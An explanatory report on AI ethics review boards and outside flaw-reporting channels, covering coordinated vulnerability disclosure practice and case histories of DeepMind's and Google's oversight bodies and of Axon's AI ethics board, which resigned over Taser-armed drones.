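# Ethics Review Boards and Outside Reporting of Flaws at AI Companies

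## What ethics boards and outside reporting channels are

An ethics review board is a standing group that examines an organisation's projects or policies for ethical problems. An outside reporting channel is an address, form or programme that people who do not work for a company can use to tell it about problems with its systems. Many AI companies have one or the other, and some have both. Both let people outside the team that builds a product object to it, though a board can do so before release, while outside reporters usually do so once the system is in use.

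The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), which advised the European Commission, covered both ethics boards and outside reporting channels in its *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), a list of questions companies can use to assess their own AI systems. One question in the accountability section is whether the company considered "establishing an AI ethics review board or a similar mechanism". Another is whether it has set up a process for third parties, including suppliers, end-users, distributors and workers, "to report potential vulnerabilities, risks or biases in the AI system".

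The question about boards is worded more softly than the one about reporting. A company that considered a board and decided against it can truthfully answer yes to the first, whereas only a company with a working process can answer yes to the second. *AI High-Level Expert Group Publishes Ethics Checklist* (Wahl, 2020) explains that ALTAI is a tool for self-assessment, so neither answer has consequences. AI HLEG adds in its glossary that a board's members should be diverse and free of economic influence, with authority and access to information in proportion to their task, but does not specify there whether management has to obey them.

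### Where the two arrangements come from

Company ethics boards are modeled on the committees that review research on human beings, called institutional review boards in the United States. Under the US rules for food and drug research in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a board may approve a study, require changes before approving it, or reject it. The institution's officials may stop a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not. The general federal rules on human subjects, excerpted by Heidelberg University, require a board to have at least five members, including one from outside science. They also bar anyone with a conflicting interest from taking part in a review except to provide information.

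The committee's power can continue after a study begins. The 2024 version of the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known international statement of ethics for medical research, says committees must have the right to withdraw approval and suspend ongoing research. The 2013 version gave them only the right to monitor it. Helen Kara's blog post *Helsinki revisions and their implications* (2025) points out that many committees still don't monitor research, so they may not use the new powers either.

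A company that founds an ethics board copies the form of these committees, but the board has the power to refuse only if the company grants it or a law imposes it. A board is advisory if management may ignore its decisions and binding otherwise.

Reporting channels come from software security. An outsider who finds a vulnerability in a program has no veto over its sale. But, as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reminded federal agencies in *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), anyone who knows of a vulnerability can publish it at any time, without warning. Software makers therefore have a reason to provide a way to report it privately first. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), now part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has acted as a go-between for reporters and makers since it was founded in 1988, according to its *CERT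 Guide to CVD*. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the reporter tells the maker privately so that a fix can be ready before the public learns of the problem.

In this tradition, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit to break a system's security. AI systems also go wrong without an attacker, as when a hiring tool marks down women. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the wider term "flaw" for any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A flaw may never have hurt anyone, whereas an incident is an event in which harm, loss or a breach of policy has already happened.

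### Five choices in designing a board

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) breaks setting up a board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making process and resources. The paper reasons from a handful of existing boards and did not measure how well any of them worked, so its conclusions are best read as informed expectations.

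An ethics board's responsibilities determine when it can step in. It might review each model release, advise the company's directors, or receive complaints from employees who have seen misconduct. Release reviews come at a crucial point because many harms from accidents and misuse begin with deployment. Advice to the directors can cover broader decisions, such as research priorities or military contracts, but has little effect if the directors care mainly about profit. The board could also help with risk assessments, though other teams may become less thorough if they expect it to catch what they miss.

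The main legal choice is between an internal board of employees and an external board, which is a separate legal entity under contract to the company. Employees hear more and understand the company better, but they risk their careers by objecting, and senior management can dissolve their board at will. An external board is more independent and can hold the company to a contract, but it takes longer to learn what is going on inside. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed content on Facebook and Instagram, is an elaborate example of this separation. Meta pays money into a trust, the trust funds a company, and that company contracts with the board's members, although Meta appointed the trustees.

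The company's directors can pick the ethics board's first members themselves or leave the choice to a formation committee with more time and expertise. A poor choice can end the board, as it did at Google in 2019. If the board then fills its own vacancies, the company has less chance to influence it over the years. Schuett and colleagues would let a member be removed only for special reasons, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never for the member's decisions. Members who work an hour or two a week can comment on a policy, but they can hardly audit a company's risk management.

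The rules for making decisions affect whether an ethics board can act. If a vote needs a very large majority, or a meeting needs nearly every member present, the board will tend to do nothing. If only the company can call a special meeting, the board cannot respond to an emergency that the company would rather keep quiet. Most importantly, the company has to settle whether the board's decisions bind it. A contract can give an external board that power, perhaps with a clause that lets the directors override it by an equally large majority. Even then, the board cannot physically stop a release, and the most the company faces legally is liability for breach of contract. An advisory board can only apply pressure in other ways, such as publishing its advice or having members resign in public. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's, and those powers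 concerned content moderation.

A board's resources are money, information and outside expertise. A company that pays its board directly each year can use the payments as leverage. To avoid this, Meta funded a trust several years ahead for its board, which has an annual budget of $20 million. Information is harder to secure because an external board sees only what is public and what the company chooses to share. The company may withhold a document or bury the important page in a long one. Board members can cross-check what they receive by talking to employees or commissioning an outside audit, if they have the time and budget.

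Companies therefore have the least reason to make the choices that would make a board strong. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept an external board with binding powers, because it would limit their own power. They still recommend boards as one extra layer of defence among several.

### One flaw from discovery to publication

Coordinated disclosure is easiest to understand with ordinary software. Suppose a researcher testing a PDF reader discovers that a specially built file lets a stranger run commands on the computer of whoever opens it. The researcher confirms that the attack works and goes no further. CISA and partner agencies in the US, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain advise companies to limit testers to the least exploitation needed to confirm a flaw, in their July 2026 guide *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*.

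On 1 March the researcher sends the maker a private report explaining what the vulnerability is, how to reproduce it, and what an attacker could do with it. If the maker lists no contact address or does not reply, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The maker should acknowledge the report quickly, and CISA gives two to three business days as an example. CISA also recommends keeping such reports out of the ordinary customer support queue, where staff may overlook them or accidentally disclose them.

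Next, the company triages the report, making a first judgment of its validity and urgency. An analyst checks whether the malicious file does what the researcher described, whether the company already knew about the flaw, and how much damage an attacker could do. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* warns that even valid reports compete for the developers' time. The developers then write a fix. Good practice is to let the researcher test it before release, since a first patch may be incomplete, and to search the rest of the program for the same kind of mistake.

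Finally, the maker releases the update and publishes an advisory that describes the vulnerability, lists the affected versions and gives a standard catalogue number (a CVE identifier). If the researcher agrees, the maker also credits them in the advisory. Some makers are tempted to leave out the advisory and include the fix in a routine update, but then users don't know the update is urgent, and fewer install it.

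The maker of a product customarily has 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes the details. This limit was a response to slow fixes. For over a decade, Google's security researchers had let the maker decide when they could publish, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Project Zero, the Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, now attaches a deadline to every report. In the PDF example, the deadline would fall on 30 May. If the maker released a fix on 20 April, Project Zero would publish the details on 20 May, which gives users 30 days to update. If the maker promised a fix by 13 June, the team could grant up to 14 days' grace. Without a fix or such a promise, it would publish on 30 May. For a vulnerability that attackers are already using, the limit is seven days.

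One objection to publishing an unfixed vulnerability is that it endangers users. Google Project Zero replies that its reports usually describe only part of what an attacker needs, and that anyone able to build the rest could have found another way in. Of the 2,131 vulnerabilities under its deadline that were open or fixed as of July 2025, it had published 95 without a patch available, which means makers had fixed 95.5% in time. These are the team's own figures. Project Zero has Google's name behind it and acknowledges that some makers put its reports ahead of others that carry no deadline, so a lone researcher may not get fixes as quickly.

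Disclosure practice is still changing. Since July 2025, Project Zero has publicly announced each report within about a week of making it, naming the maker and the product but giving no technical details (Willis, 2025). Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page shows the 90-day limit still in force in November 2026. Others think the limit is too long now that AI speeds up the search for vulnerabilities. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* cites the case of Hyunwoo Kim, a researcher who agreed with Linux distributors on five days of secrecy. Other people had independently found the same class of vulnerability and published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch. A shorter deadline would not have prevented this, because the agreement depended on nobody else finding the vulnerability.

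### Contact address, disclosure policy and bug bounty

A company that says it welcomes reports may offer as little as a contact address that somebody reads. A disclosure policy adds published rules on how outsiders may test the company's systems and report what they find. A bug bounty is a disclosure policy that also pays for valid reports.

CISA treated security contacts, disclosure policies, and bounties separately in its 2020 orders to US federal agencies. Each agency had 30 days to set up a monitored security address for its web domains and 180 days to publish a disclosure policy. The policy had to name the systems open to testing, describe the permitted methods, allow anonymous reports, tell reporters when to expect an acknowledgement, and promise not to pursue legal action over good-faith research. CISA did not require bounties, which attract people who would not otherwise look for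 flaws but can also bring in many poor reports.

According to CISA, people give up on reporting flaws because they cannot find where to write, because they hear nothing back and conclude that nobody is fixing the problem, or because they fear a lawsuit. A contact address solves only the first problem. To address the other two, a company needs a policy that promises to reply to reporters and not to sue them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found no established policy at 36% of 264 AI vendors.

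### Questions to put to any channel

A company's reporting channel can be judged by who may report, what they may report, what protection they get, what the recipient promises in return, and who else is told.

Some channels are open to everyone, while others are open only to invited or registered researchers. CISA advises against restricting who can report by conditions such as age or nationality. Whether people can report anonymously also affects who comes forward, and Longpre and colleagues found that only three of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed allowed it.

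A reporting channel's scope is the set of systems and kinds of flaw that the company accepts reports about. This scope is hard to define for AI. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that someone plants in a web page or document, and that the model then follows as if its user had written it. Either may be a security problem, a content problem or both, and a biased answer may fit no category on the reporting form. Jailbreaks were among the flaws most commonly out of scope in the policies that Piao and colleagues read.

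Safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or the loss of their accounts. Under the sample clause in CISA's guide, the company treats research that follows its policy as authorised, and says so if a third party sues the researcher. A company can waive only its own legal claims this way.

A careful policy sets dates by which the company will acknowledge a report and fix the flaw, and it lets the reporter eventually publish. Nine of the 12 systems in the survey allowed public disclosure. If a bounty is paid only in return for silence, the company decides whether anyone else hears of the flaw. CISA advises against such non-disclosure agreements.

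Who else learns of a flaw matters more for AI than for the PDF program, because one jailbreak may work on several companies' models. Eight of the 12 systems coordinated with other organisations in some way, yet Longpre and colleagues found that recipients rarely shared reports with others who were affected, so the reporter has to write to each company separately. CERT/CC keeps a case open as long as someone still needs to know about it.

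## Google and DeepMind: three outside bodies and what became of them

Google agreed to its first AI ethics board in January 2014, when it bought DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded the London company in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that could do any intellectual task a person can. A second body, a panel of outsiders, began reviewing DeepMind's work with hospitals in 2016. Google announced a third, an advisory council on AI, in 2019 and dissolved it nine days later.

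### The board promised in 2014

The public learned of the ethics board through a leak. Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported on 26 January that Google had agreed to set one up as part of its purchase of DeepMind. The board's job was to make sure nobody abused the technology. DeepMind's senior staff later confirmed that the board existed, but The Guardian reported in January 2017 that the company would not say who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had officially met. The newspaper had asked many times and received one answer on the record. Later that year, Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) dated the board's start to early 2016, two years after the purchase. The board's members and agenda were still secret.

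Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), an article in The Economist's magazine 1843, gives the fullest account of the ethics board's powers. According to a person familiar with the deal, Google and DeepMind signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the year before the purchase. If DeepMind ever built AGI, the board would control the core technology, and Google could not take it over on its own. By this account, the board was binding, at least on paper. Schuett and colleagues did not count it in 2023, when they knew of no binding ethics board except Meta's.

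The promise was weaker than it sounds. It concerned AGI, which nobody had built, so it gave the board no obvious say over DeepMind's existing products. Another of Hodson's sources said that all three founders sat on the board, which suggests that the agreement was meant to keep AGI in the founders' hands at least as much as to bring in outside judgment. Neither company published the contract, so outsiders could not hold Google to it, and DeepMind would have had to enforce it against its own sole shareholder.

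DeepMind's managers evidently wanted something firmer, and negotiated with Google for years over an independent legal structure for their most sensitive research, according to the Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, reports that their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form that non-profit groups use. Google called off the talks in April 2021. From then on, Singh reported, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work, which is close to the reverse of what the 2014 agreement reportedly provided.

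According to Hodson, there was also an informal protection because many researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Google had reason to fear losing them to competitors. Hassabis has since stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman, as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported in August.

### DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers

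DeepMind was far more open about its second body, a panel of Independent Reviewers that it announced when it launched a health division in February 2016. The division's main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted hospital staff to signs of acute kidney injury, a sudden and often symptomless loss of kidney function. Streams applied a standard algorithm from England's National Health Service (NHS) and did not yet use AI.

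Suleyman, who led the division, chose nine reviewers from health care, technology and public life, none of whom had worked with him before. They elected Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, as their chair. According to the panel's first annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017), they signed no non-disclosure agreement and could speak to the press whenever they liked. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom they could hire without its approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind covered the difference. The reviewers were unpaid.

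These terms solved much of the information problem that Schuett and colleagues describe, since the panel could see unredacted contracts and send its own specialists into the data centre. Hetan Shah, then executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, praised the arrangement in comments collected by the Science Media Centre and urged other companies that handle sensitive data to copy it. But the panel was advisory, so it could criticise a project publicly but could not stop it.

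The panel's hardest case involved data that DeepMind received before the panel existed. In October and November 2015, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, sent DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients to test Streams. New Scientist published a critical article in April 2016, and that November DeepMind and the trust replaced the original agreement with a stricter one.

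The panel asked Peter Wainman, a data lawyer at the firm Mills & Reeve, whether DeepMind had broken the law. The answer depended on whether DeepMind was a controller under data protection law, which decides how to use personal data and answers for it, or a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. Wainman concluded that the Royal Free was the controller and DeepMind only a processor. He found no evidence that DeepMind had violated its agreements or breached confidence. The hospital was therefore legally responsible for any failure to protect the data during testing, and the panel declined to comment further because it had no role in reviewing the hospital.

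The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, finished investigating the day before the panel's report came out in July 2017 and ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act when it supplied the records. The panel's second report, DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), notes that the Commissioner agreed with Wainman about who was the controller. It also reprints DeepMind's apology, in which the company wrote, "We got that wrong and we need to do better." DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the rules on patient data and had thought of its work as technology for clinicians, when it should also have answered to patients and the public.

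DeepMind criticized itself more harshly here than its reviewers had. The only concern they formally listed about the transfer was that the original agreement lacked clarity, a problem the new agreement had already corrected. They had treated the case mainly as a legal question. An ethics panel could also have asked whether DeepMind should have accepted 1.6 million people's records to test a kidney app, regardless of who was legally responsible.

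The panel got results on practical matters. Its security contractor found 11 vulnerabilities in DeepMind's systems, ten of low severity and one medium, and DeepMind fixed some and scheduled work on others. A button in Streams asked clinicians "Will you see this person" and took a yes-or-no answer, which the panel's experts considered ambiguous. The panel's ergonomics consultants suggested changes, and DeepMind replaced the yes-or-no answer with three options. The panel also asked DeepMind to publish all future contracts with the public sector, and the company put its agreements with hospitals in Taunton and Yeovil online. Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, promised more work with patients and the public. A year later the reviewers called this the area that had changed most, though they criticised DeepMind for the lack of diversity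 in its patient group and for paying members in shopping vouchers.

None of these changes threatened DeepMind's plans, but the second report, in June 2018, raised questions that might. The reviewers drew up 12 principles for health technology companies, on subjects such as reasonable profit, competition and the freedom of staff to raise concerns, and DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge its work by them. The panel planned to ask the company for a self-assessment every year. It also pressed DeepMind to explain how it meant to make money, which BloombergQuint reported under the headline *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018).

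Most importantly, the reviewers asked whether Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, could order DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do, and whether a new chief executive could drop the commitments that went beyond what the law required. They recommended that DeepMind find ways to make such commitments last through a change of leadership or a decision by its owners. They also pointed out that DeepMind's website promised never to connect patient data to Google accounts or services, while its breast-screening project was going to use a Google cloud service. They did not consider this dangerous, but they wanted the company to explain exactly what it had promised.

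In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, DeepMind's clinical lead, Dominic King, stressed that the company's contracts allowed it to use patient data only on the hospitals' instructions. He promised to make this clearer and to share a business model later. His reply contained no mechanism for protecting promises that went beyond the contracts.

Five months later Google took over DeepMind Health, and both the division and the panel created to review it came to an end. Google announced a new unit, Google Health, on 8 November 2018, and news followed five days later that DeepMind Health would join it. Hodson found through freedom of information requests that the partner hospitals had received three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". It appeared to Hodson that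 Google had broken that promise. DeepMind replied that contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent, and that Google still could not use the data for its other products. Royal Free London later confirmed that Streams and its team were moving to Google Health UK.

One reviewer, Mike Bracken, had already resigned in December 2017. According to several people who spoke to Hodson, he left because he feared that the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight. He had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman had scoffed. A DeepMind spokesperson had no recollection of this. Huppert argued that the panel had delivered "more radical governance" than Bracken expected, because its members could speak openly and had no duty of confidentiality.

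Each had a point. A panel member could publish the warning about Alphabet, which a director with a duty of confidentiality could not have done, but had no vote on what happened next. Bracken's remedy might not have saved the division either, since a company's sole shareholder can generally replace its directors.

After Bracken left, the panel became better paid and slightly less independent. The reviewers had argued that unpaid work favoured people whose employers could spare them, and proposed a fee of £6,157 a year. Under the new terms, the panel's chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members, but DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision. The panel agreed to these terms and to DeepMind's request for at least five working days' notice before reviewers published anything outside the annual report.

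### The council that lasted nine days

Google's next outside body, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), covered the whole company. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced it on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. In June 2018, Google had published its AI Principles, which set out what it would and would not build, after a staff revolt forced it to retreat from a military cloud-computing contract.

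Five of the eight members were academics: the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the language-processing specialist De Kai, the computer scientist and AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. William Burns had been US deputy secretary of state. Dyan Gibbens ran Trumbull, a company that worked on unmanned systems for energy and defence. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington.

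Walker planned four meetings in 2019, starting in April. The members would discuss difficult cases under the AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) also lists military applications. The members' role was to offer "diverse perspectives to inform our work", so the council was purely advisory. Google would publish a report summarising the discussions, whereas DeepMind's reviewers had written their own.

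The objections started at once. St Leger, in *Google dissolves AI ethics council*, describes criticism of Gibbens for heading a military drone company, which was sensitive because the council grew out of a dispute over military work. James drew more anger for opposing LGBT rights. A staff group called Googlers Against Transphobia wrote an open letter arguing that AI most harms people who already face discrimination. Its examples included systems that fail to recognise trans people and tools that help police profile immigrants. Hundreds of employees signed a petition to remove James, according to Bergen (2019) in *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. One of the eight members declined the invitation within a week.

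There is a reasonable case for a politically mixed board. People of all political views use Google's products, and a board whose members all share the outlook of Google's staff may miss objections that much of the public would raise. Its approval would also mean little to people who don't share that outlook. Conservatives have their own worries about AI, including how it handles religion and political speech. A company that hopes for stable regulation also needs to understand legislators of all parties.

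Critics answered that appointing James was a poor way to get that breadth. Part of the council's job was to judge whether AI treats people fairly, and she had publicly taken positions against some of the people most at risk of unfair treatment. Someone can be conservative on taxes, defence or regulation without that conflict. Google's list was also lopsided, with the head of a conservative think tank but nobody from a civil rights organisation. The critics seem to have the stronger argument, though it applies to one appointment and not to the principle of a mixed board.

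The council's weak remit made the dispute worse. It had no decisions or published advice, so people could judge it only by its members, and a seat on it looked more like Google's endorsement of the person than a job.

Google could have removed James and kept the other members, which would have meant a fight with conservatives, or kept her and fought its own staff. On 4 April it ended the council instead. It said the council "can't function as we wanted" in "the current environment" and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions. In its statement, Google blamed circumstances and did not discuss how it had chosen the members.

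### The internal reviews that remained

After the outside council collapsed, Google still had an internal review process for its AI Principles. 9to5Google describes three groups. A responsible innovation team, which includes social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, makes the first assessment. Senior experts from across Alphabet advise on technical questions and particular applications. A council of senior executives handles the hardest cases and any that affect several products. Google did not name the members of any group.

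Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* explains how a case reaches the reviewers. A team starting work on a model or product feature can talk to specialists during office hours and ask for tests for unfair results. Before launch, the team can request an AI Principles review. The reviewers then rate the risk by how much harm people and society would suffer if the safeguards were missing or failed, and compare the case with earlier ones.

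As described, the review starts when the people who want to launch the product request it. A hospital researcher, by contrast, may not begin a study until a review board approves it. The executives who settle the hardest cases also work for the company that stands to profit from the products under review. Unlike all three outside bodies, however, they can stop a launch.

It is hard to tell how often they do so. VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews* covers the first six months, to December 2018. During that time the reviews led Google to modify some research on visual speech recognition, which works out words from lip movements, and to hold off on a commercial offering. Google later reported thousands of reviews since 2019, but without the number of refusals, that total is little evidence of how strict the reviewers are.

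Google has also moved the people who do this work several times. In April 2024 it transferred the responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind so that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. Other responsibility teams had recently moved to its trust and safety department. In 2025 Google revised the AI Principles, the standard that the reviewers apply.

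Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) describes the current arrangement. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and separate expert reviews cover the applications built on those models. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board of directors, advises on long-term risks and opportunities. Outsiders take part in testing, but the decision to release stays inside the company. For Gemini 3, Google gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute and commissioned assessments from companies such as Apollo Research. It also runs a bounty for AI flaws.

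In August 2026 Google began moving DeepMind's AI responsibility unit, about 90 people, into global affairs, the department that handles lobbying and public policy. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says the unit tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and make it harder to see what the Gemini teams were building. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds the worry that they would be slower to detect threats. Google had reasoned similarly about access in 2024, when it wanted such teams close to the people building the models.

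On 12 November 2026 two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee to allow a ballot on union recognition for DeepMind staff in London, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED. Roughly 1,000 people would qualify, and many of those involved object to the company's military contracts. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), which draws on conversations with two of the union's supporters, reports that the group wants a collective agreement that lets staff refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially work that would help armies automate killing or governments conduct surveillance. Such a right would not depend on a committee that Google could dissolve, and the law would oblige the company to respect the ballot result. Google DeepMind told WIRED that it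 had listened both to staff who wanted a union and to those who did not, and had acted in good faith throughout.

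## Axon: an advisory board that published its advice and resigned

Axon's AI Ethics Board had no more formal power than the council Google dissolved in 2019, but it lasted four years and published much of its advice. Axon, based in Arizona, makes Tasers, weapons that fire barbed probes and use electricity to make a person's muscles contract. It is also the largest US producer of police body cameras and sells the software police forces use to manage their footage. About 94% of American police agencies issue Tasers, so Axon's design decisions can affect policing across the country.

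### How the board was set up

Axon founded the board in 2018 to advise it on AI products for policing, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). By June 2019 the board had 11 members with backgrounds in computer science, privacy, civil liberties and law enforcement. Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University, chaired it. The Policing Project, a non-profit centre he directs at the university, drafted the board's agendas and reports.

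Axon chose the first members, who then suggested others for the board to ratify. The company offered each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, though some declined the money or gave it to charity.

At its first meeting the board established operating principles, written as promises from Axon. The company would let the board discuss any new AI application or police technology that might carry substantial ethical risks, consult it before launching a product that raised ethical concerns, and explain how Axon's algorithms worked and what data they were trained on. Employees with concerns could go to a manager outside the AI team or to a board member who acted as ombudsperson. The principles did not oblige Axon to follow the board's advice, and they set no penalty for failing to consult the board.

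Unlike DeepMind's health reviewers, Axon's board members signed non-disclosure agreements. They had to keep quiet about products that were in development or that Axon had dropped, but could speak freely once a product was public. In return, they saw Axon's plans early. The board reported in 2019 that Axon had never refused it information, although members had once learned about a product's development shortly before the meeting to discuss it.

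Most of the people Axon invited from civil liberties and racial justice groups declined, some partly because of the secrecy the agreements required. *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology* (Segarra, 2018) reported that more than 40 organisations published a critical letter on the day of the board's first meeting in April 2018. They argued that real-time face recognition on body cameras could never be ethical, and that the board would lack legitimacy unless it put people from heavily policed communities at the centre of its work.

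### Face recognition and number-plate readers

The board spent most of its first year on face recognition. It was mainly concerned with face matching, which identifies a person by comparing their face with a database. Members examined three uses that seemed relatively uncontroversial: identifying a driver who has forgotten their licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a most-wanted list.

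Each use was more complicated than it looked. Asking for the driver's consent is a weak safeguard, because people often don't feel free to refuse a police officer. A false match with the most-wanted list could lead an officer to expect a confrontation with an innocent person. If police extended the list to everyone with an open warrant, most of the people on it would be wanted for minor offences.

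In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to use on body cameras. The board said the technology would first have to become far more accurate and work equally well across races, ethnicities and genders, and left open whether using it would be ethical even then. It asked Axon not to develop any face-matching products, either for cameras or for its evidence software.

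Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, made the narrower promise that Axon would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", according to his statement in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*.

The board's role in causing this decision is uncertain. Smith had already told investors in 2018 that the technology was too inaccurate, as Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras* reported. Legislators in California and Massachusetts were also considering bans, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Axon’s Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body Cameras*. The board may have mainly led Axon to make a business judgment into a public commitment and give reasons for it.

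The board's second report, in October 2019, covered automated number-plate readers, cameras that read and record the plates of passing cars. Axon had announced that it would start making them. Police already used these readers widely with little regulation, and the board tried to limit the harm rather than keep Axon out of the market. It made 15 recommendations, according to the Policing Project's *Reports of the Axon Ai Ethics Board*.

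Members later credited the board with getting Axon to promote legislation on plate readers and to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media.

### The vote on Taser drones

In 2021 Axon told the board about ION, a planned Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot and fire remotely. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes how the board spent more than a year on the proposal.

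The members judged the use they found most persuasive. A Taser has a range of 25 feet at most, so officers facing an armed person often resort to a gun, which they can fire from further away. A drone could bring the Taser within range and perhaps save that person's life. The board considered only a small trial of this use, under safeguards it designed. The Taser would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing it was allowed. Officers would have to be at the scene, and local legislators would have to approve the programme. Axon would disable the drones of any force that misused them.

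It was unclear whether Tasers replace guns. Axon agreed to fund a literature review, which found only three studies that addressed cause and effect. In Chicago, overall use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers, without a matching fall in gun use, though force declined after Axon changed its training materials. In a British study, officers used force 23% more often on shifts with Tasers, but the researchers had not randomly chosen which officers carried them. In Las Vegas, officers used Tasers in place of more severe force, but only in a training exercise where nobody was in danger.

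In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the trial. The minority argued that American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year, and that the safeguards were strong enough to justify a trial in a few cities. The majority doubted that police would keep to the safeguards. The United States has some 18,000 police agencies that vary widely in quality, officers almost never pay damages themselves, and many who are dismissed by one agency find work at another. A successful trial could also lead to sales to agencies much less careful than those that took part. Both sides wanted fewer police shootings and had worked on the same safeguards, but they disagreed, mainly about how police would behave once they had the weapon.

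The members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway. Axon had agreed to let them publish a report on their reasoning, and they had begun writing it.

### The announcement and the resignations

Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote, Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) describes drones that would sit in school ceilings, inside housings that resembled smoke detectors. When a teacher pressed a panic button, a remote pilot would fly a drone at the attacker and fire up to four Taser darts. If those failed, the pilot could ram the attacker with the drone.

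Axon told the board about the plan shortly before announcing it publicly. Friedman said he "begged" Smith not to announce it without consulting the board, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*.

Smith had proposed drones in schools in a 2019 book, before the Uvalde shooting. He told the Associated Press that he went public partly because he was "catastrophically disappointed" in the police there, who took more than an hour to confront the gunman. In Axon's press release, he argued that the only viable response to a mass shooter was another person with a gun, and that the country needed a better response. He denied exploiting the shooting and said the idea belonged in the public debate on school safety. Friedman replied that Axon would need a couple of years to build anything, so it had time to consult the board first. Both men's comments are in MPR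 News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

Smith had a point that weapons in schools are a matter for public debate, which a confidential board cannot replace. But he could have consulted the board and then published the proposal along with its objections, which were practical as well as ethical. Mass shooters often wear body armour, which can defeat a Taser. Closed doors would block the drones, though Axon later suggested cutting openings in every door. The plan also relied on cameras throughout each school, although the board had warned Axon for years against constant surveillance.

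On 6 June nine of the 12 members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they acknowledged that they were "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before. They resigned because the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them and rushed ahead with a plan they considered harmful. The members had never evaluated armed drones in schools, although the operating principles also promised them a discussion whenever Axon was considering a risky technology. That promise would have applied even if Axon had argued that it was only announcing development, not launching a product.

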